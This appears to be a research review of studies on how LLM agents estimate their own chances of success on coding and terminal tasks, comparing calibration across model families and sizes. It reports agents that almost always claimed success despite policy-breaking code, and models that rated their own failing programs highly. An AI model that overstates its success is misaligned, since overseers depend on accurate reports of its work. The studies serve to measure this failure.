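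Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define this probability as

P(an agent using model M succeeds at task t | information available)

Before starting work, an agent can base its estimate only on the task and the existing code. The same agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so the calibrated estimate is its long-run success rate, which is 0.25 for a task it would solve in 8 of 32 attempts. After the work, the code either passes or fails, so a perfect judge would answer 0 or 1. Estimates should therefore become more useful as the work goes on, but they often don't.

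### Predictions before any code exists

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, December 2025) began with short tasks from BigCodeBench. The researchers asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for the probability that they would solve each task, and separately had them attempt it. Hidden reasoning was turned off because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its prediction.

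Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In the Claude family, the overestimate fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. Most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in either measure.

The Claude trend isn't evidence about the effect of size, because Barkan and colleagues ordered the models by their average score on four benchmarks, and Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts. Llama is the only one of the three families with published sizes, and its more capable models were no less overconfident.

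BigCodeBench was also one of the four benchmarks. A model that solves more BigCodeBench tasks moves up the order, and its overestimate shrinks even if its predictions stay the same. The rise in AUROC doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the confidence values of newer Claude models improved.

### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, which it could accept or decline. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The model kept a record of its earlier contracts and their outcomes. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve the next one, and ran 512 sequences.

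With half the contracts solvable, the expected profit per contract is

0.5 × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Accepting every contract earns nothing on average, and so does declining them all. A perfect forecaster earns $0.50 on average. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the others earns $0.15.

By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of its offers, and its profits rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had begun to use the ranking ability it already had. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite their past failures.

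More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Because the design fixed the success rate at 50%, differences in accuracy can't explain these results. Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor decisions came from the estimates.

### An estimate after every step

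The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from Python projects. Ten OpenAI and Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, such as running a command or editing a file. Each model estimated its chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked on the tasks, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each task. GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, was the only one whose overconfidence fell substantially. The final estimates ranked tasks significantly better than the first ones for only four models, all from OpenAI.

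For the Sonnet models, AUROC rose and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence grew quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose slowly on tasks they later failed. The four models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (April 2026), a study of an agent working in business software, suggests a reason. Faulty code causes an immediate error message, but nothing warns the agent when working code breaks a company policy, and the agent almost always reported success. A long series of commands without errors could similarly raise an agent's confidence, even if it had misunderstood the bug.

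### Before, during and after a repository task

In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested three newer models on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks that require changes to about four files on average. A second agent, using the same model as the agent doing the work, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project but not run code. The table gives the actual success rate and the mean estimate at each stage. Some means are the success rate plus the published overestimate.

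| Model | Actual | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it. The AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. These values are very imprecise because there were so few tasks. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after for GPT, and 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after for Claude. All three differences would point in the same direction by chance one time in four. The safer conclusion is that seeing the finished code did not clearly help.

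Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible code distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the agent started, the assessor estimated a 45% chance of success because the right setting name was hard to find without outside documentation. After reading the finished change, it estimated 82%, but the change failed.

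GPT's and Claude's confidence fell during most tasks, but about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. For GPT, the ECE dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, while AUROC was 0.53 at both. The lower estimates were closer to the low success rate but no better at identifying failures. Gemini's AUROC, by contrast, rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident as they worked. The prompts may explain why this differs from Kaddour and colleagues' result. Kaddour and colleagues asked for an evaluation of the attempt so far, including any signs of confusion, and an unfinished attempt can easily look like it is failing.

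In *Last Step Matters* (August 2026), web-search agents were also overconfident partway through their tasks. Their mean confidence at the halfway point was 77%, but they succeeded only 31% of the time. Unlike the coding agents, they became much better at predicting failure close to the end.

### Asking the assessor to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried prompting the assessor to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps in the finished change before estimating its chance of success. In one task, the agent had to make a library website return a new identifier, and its change failed. The ordinary assessor had given the change an 85% chance of success, based on what looked like a sensible one-line addition. The bug-hunting assessor had identified a later function that would leave the identifier out of the output, and gave the change 25%.

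The mean estimates fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude, and ECE fell for all three. But when most changes fail, any prompt that lowers a model's estimates will lower ECE. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for changes that passed and for changes that failed, to find out whether the prompt added information.

| Model | Fall on passing changes | Fall on failing changes | AUROC, ordinary and bug-finding |
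|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55, 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered every estimate by about the same amount. Platt scaling corrected the level of the ordinary estimates much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the prompt. But the scaled estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so their low ECE is probably another case of the base-rate trap.

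For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on failing changes than on passing ones, as they should if the assessor was finding real bugs. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), so this is only a promising sign. The extra scrutiny raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

Even with the bug-finding prompt, the estimates scored worse than always predicting the base rate. The published Brier scores imply skill scores of −0.36 for GPT, −1.97 for Gemini and −0.32 for Claude. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear relation between scale and overconfidence among the three models, which differ in design and training as well as size.

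### Weak models and the Dunning–Kruger effect

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves the most. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (October 2025) tested six language models for this effect with multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It reports that overconfidence was greater in weaker models and on rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog. The smallest models, Mistral (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (8 billion), overestimated their accuracy, while GPT-4o's confidence was much closer to its actual accuracy.

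If all the models are equally confident, the weakest one overestimates itself the most, so this pattern can appear even if weak models are no worse at judging themselves. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical.

Its second measure of confidence produces the pattern because of how it is calculated. The models compared pairs of questions and chose the one they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into scores with a rating system like the one used in chess, then rescaled each model's scores so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. The average of such scores tends to lie somewhere in the middle, whatever the model's accuracy, so a weak model will seem overconfident and a strong one underconfident.

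The paper's correlations don't settle the matter either, because they relate accuracy to the difference between the two confidence measures, not to the difference between confidence and accuracy. The paper also reports the same correlation (0.775) and the same p-value (about 2 in 100 million) for models and for languages. That correlation can have that p-value with 37 languages, but with six models the p-value would be about 0.07. The study therefore adds little evidence on whether more capable models have better confidence values.

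### Nine billion and 744 billion parameters

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) provides a more informative comparison of model sizes. It tests command-line agents on tasks such as configuring a server or repairing a project. Two of its three models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have 9 billion parameters. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on such tasks. The third model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses 40 billion at a time.

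Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the five estimates. They measured the true success rate over 32 attempts at each task. The table gives the success rate and then the mean prediction, calculated by adding the published overestimate to the success rate.

| Model | TBLite (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 harder tasks) |
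|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42%, 80% | 22%, 63% |
| Tmax-9B | 55%, 77% | 32%, 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73%, 86% | 62%, 77% |

The large model overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, compared with 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. It predicted higher success rates than the small model did, so its smaller overestimate came entirely from solving more tasks. Tmax-9B's further training raised its success rate without changing its size, and also made its predictions slightly less overconfident, lowering them by 3 points on the easier set and 7 on the harder one.

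All three models predicted task difficulty much better than their own ability. Their predictions fell nearly as much as their success rates from the easier set of tasks to the harder one. But on the easier set, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 differed by only 6 points, while their success rates differed by 31 points. On one task about a web server with login tokens, both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

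The Brier scores on TBLite were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. The scores differ mostly because some models overestimate their success more than others. Subtracting each model's average overestimate from all its predictions would lower its score by the square of that overestimate, giving about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26. Always predicting each model's own success rate would give 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Even the largest model's corrected predictions would therefore score only slightly better than this constant prediction, although a correction that also adjusted their spread might do somewhat better.

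Size may matter more for judging finished work. Suvarna and colleagues had all three models score the same 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task from 0 to 1. On TBLite, picking an attempt at random would succeed 42% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever one existed would succeed 85% of the time. GLM-5.2's choices closed 53% of this gap, compared with 28% for Qwen3.5-9B and 31% for Tmax-9B. GLM-5.2 also did best on attempts by the other two models.

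Every model judged the same attempts, so a model could not improve these results just by being better at solving the tasks, as it can with ECE. The larger model was better at ranking the attempts. But GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer and was trained differently, so the advantage can't be attributed to size alone.

### The newest models judging finished work

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) had agents rebuild a program from scratch and then score their own work from 0 to 100. It compared these scores with the share of hidden tests that the program passed. Each agent's answer is a predicted score rather than a probability of success, but it can be too high or too low in the same way.

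Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, also consistently overrated its work, giving scores in the mid-90s to some programs that passed fewer than half the tests. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work by more than 10 points.

Better programs, rather than lower self-scores, may explain most of the change from overestimation in Opus 4.8 to underestimation in Opus 5. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average and overestimated itself by about 20 points, so its mean self-score was about 85. Opus 5 had an accuracy of 96.8% and underestimated itself by 10 points or slightly more, so its typical self-score was also around 85. This comparison is rough because the two models answered slightly different prompts. Opus 5 could also be badly overconfident when it failed. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gave themselves about 70 for their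 versions of the PHP language, but the two programs scored 7% and 14.5%.

The largest test of recent models is Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, from November 2026. It had ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, accept or reject 2,180 finished pieces of work, half of them wrong. The models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work, while the three GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work.

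The two groups differ mainly in strictness. Every model accepted correct work at most 15 percentage points more often than wrong work. The AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict is 0.5 plus half that difference, so no model's AUROC exceeded 0.575. These results are within the range Kaddour and colleagues found for earlier models and show no sign of progress between generations.

However, Cuadron and Gupta's test was harder than the one used by Suvarna and colleagues. Cuadron and Gupta paired each wrong submission with a correct one from the same model for the same request, so a reviewer gained nothing by recognising which requests were difficult. The agents had also usually submitted their work only after it passed their own tests, which would have removed many obvious mistakes. Suvarna and colleagues used attempts by much weaker agents, and their judges could read a log of every command and its output.

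Information from past tasks can be more useful than information from the current one. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues estimated success on SWE-bench Verified from the outcomes of similar past tasks. The AUROC was 0.775 to 0.846 across four models, compared with 0.595 to 0.806 for a classifier trained on features of the finished change, such as its size. The 500 tasks come from only 12 projects, so the estimates may partly reflect which projects were difficult. As with retrieved examples for single completions, the method may be less accurate in a project with no history.
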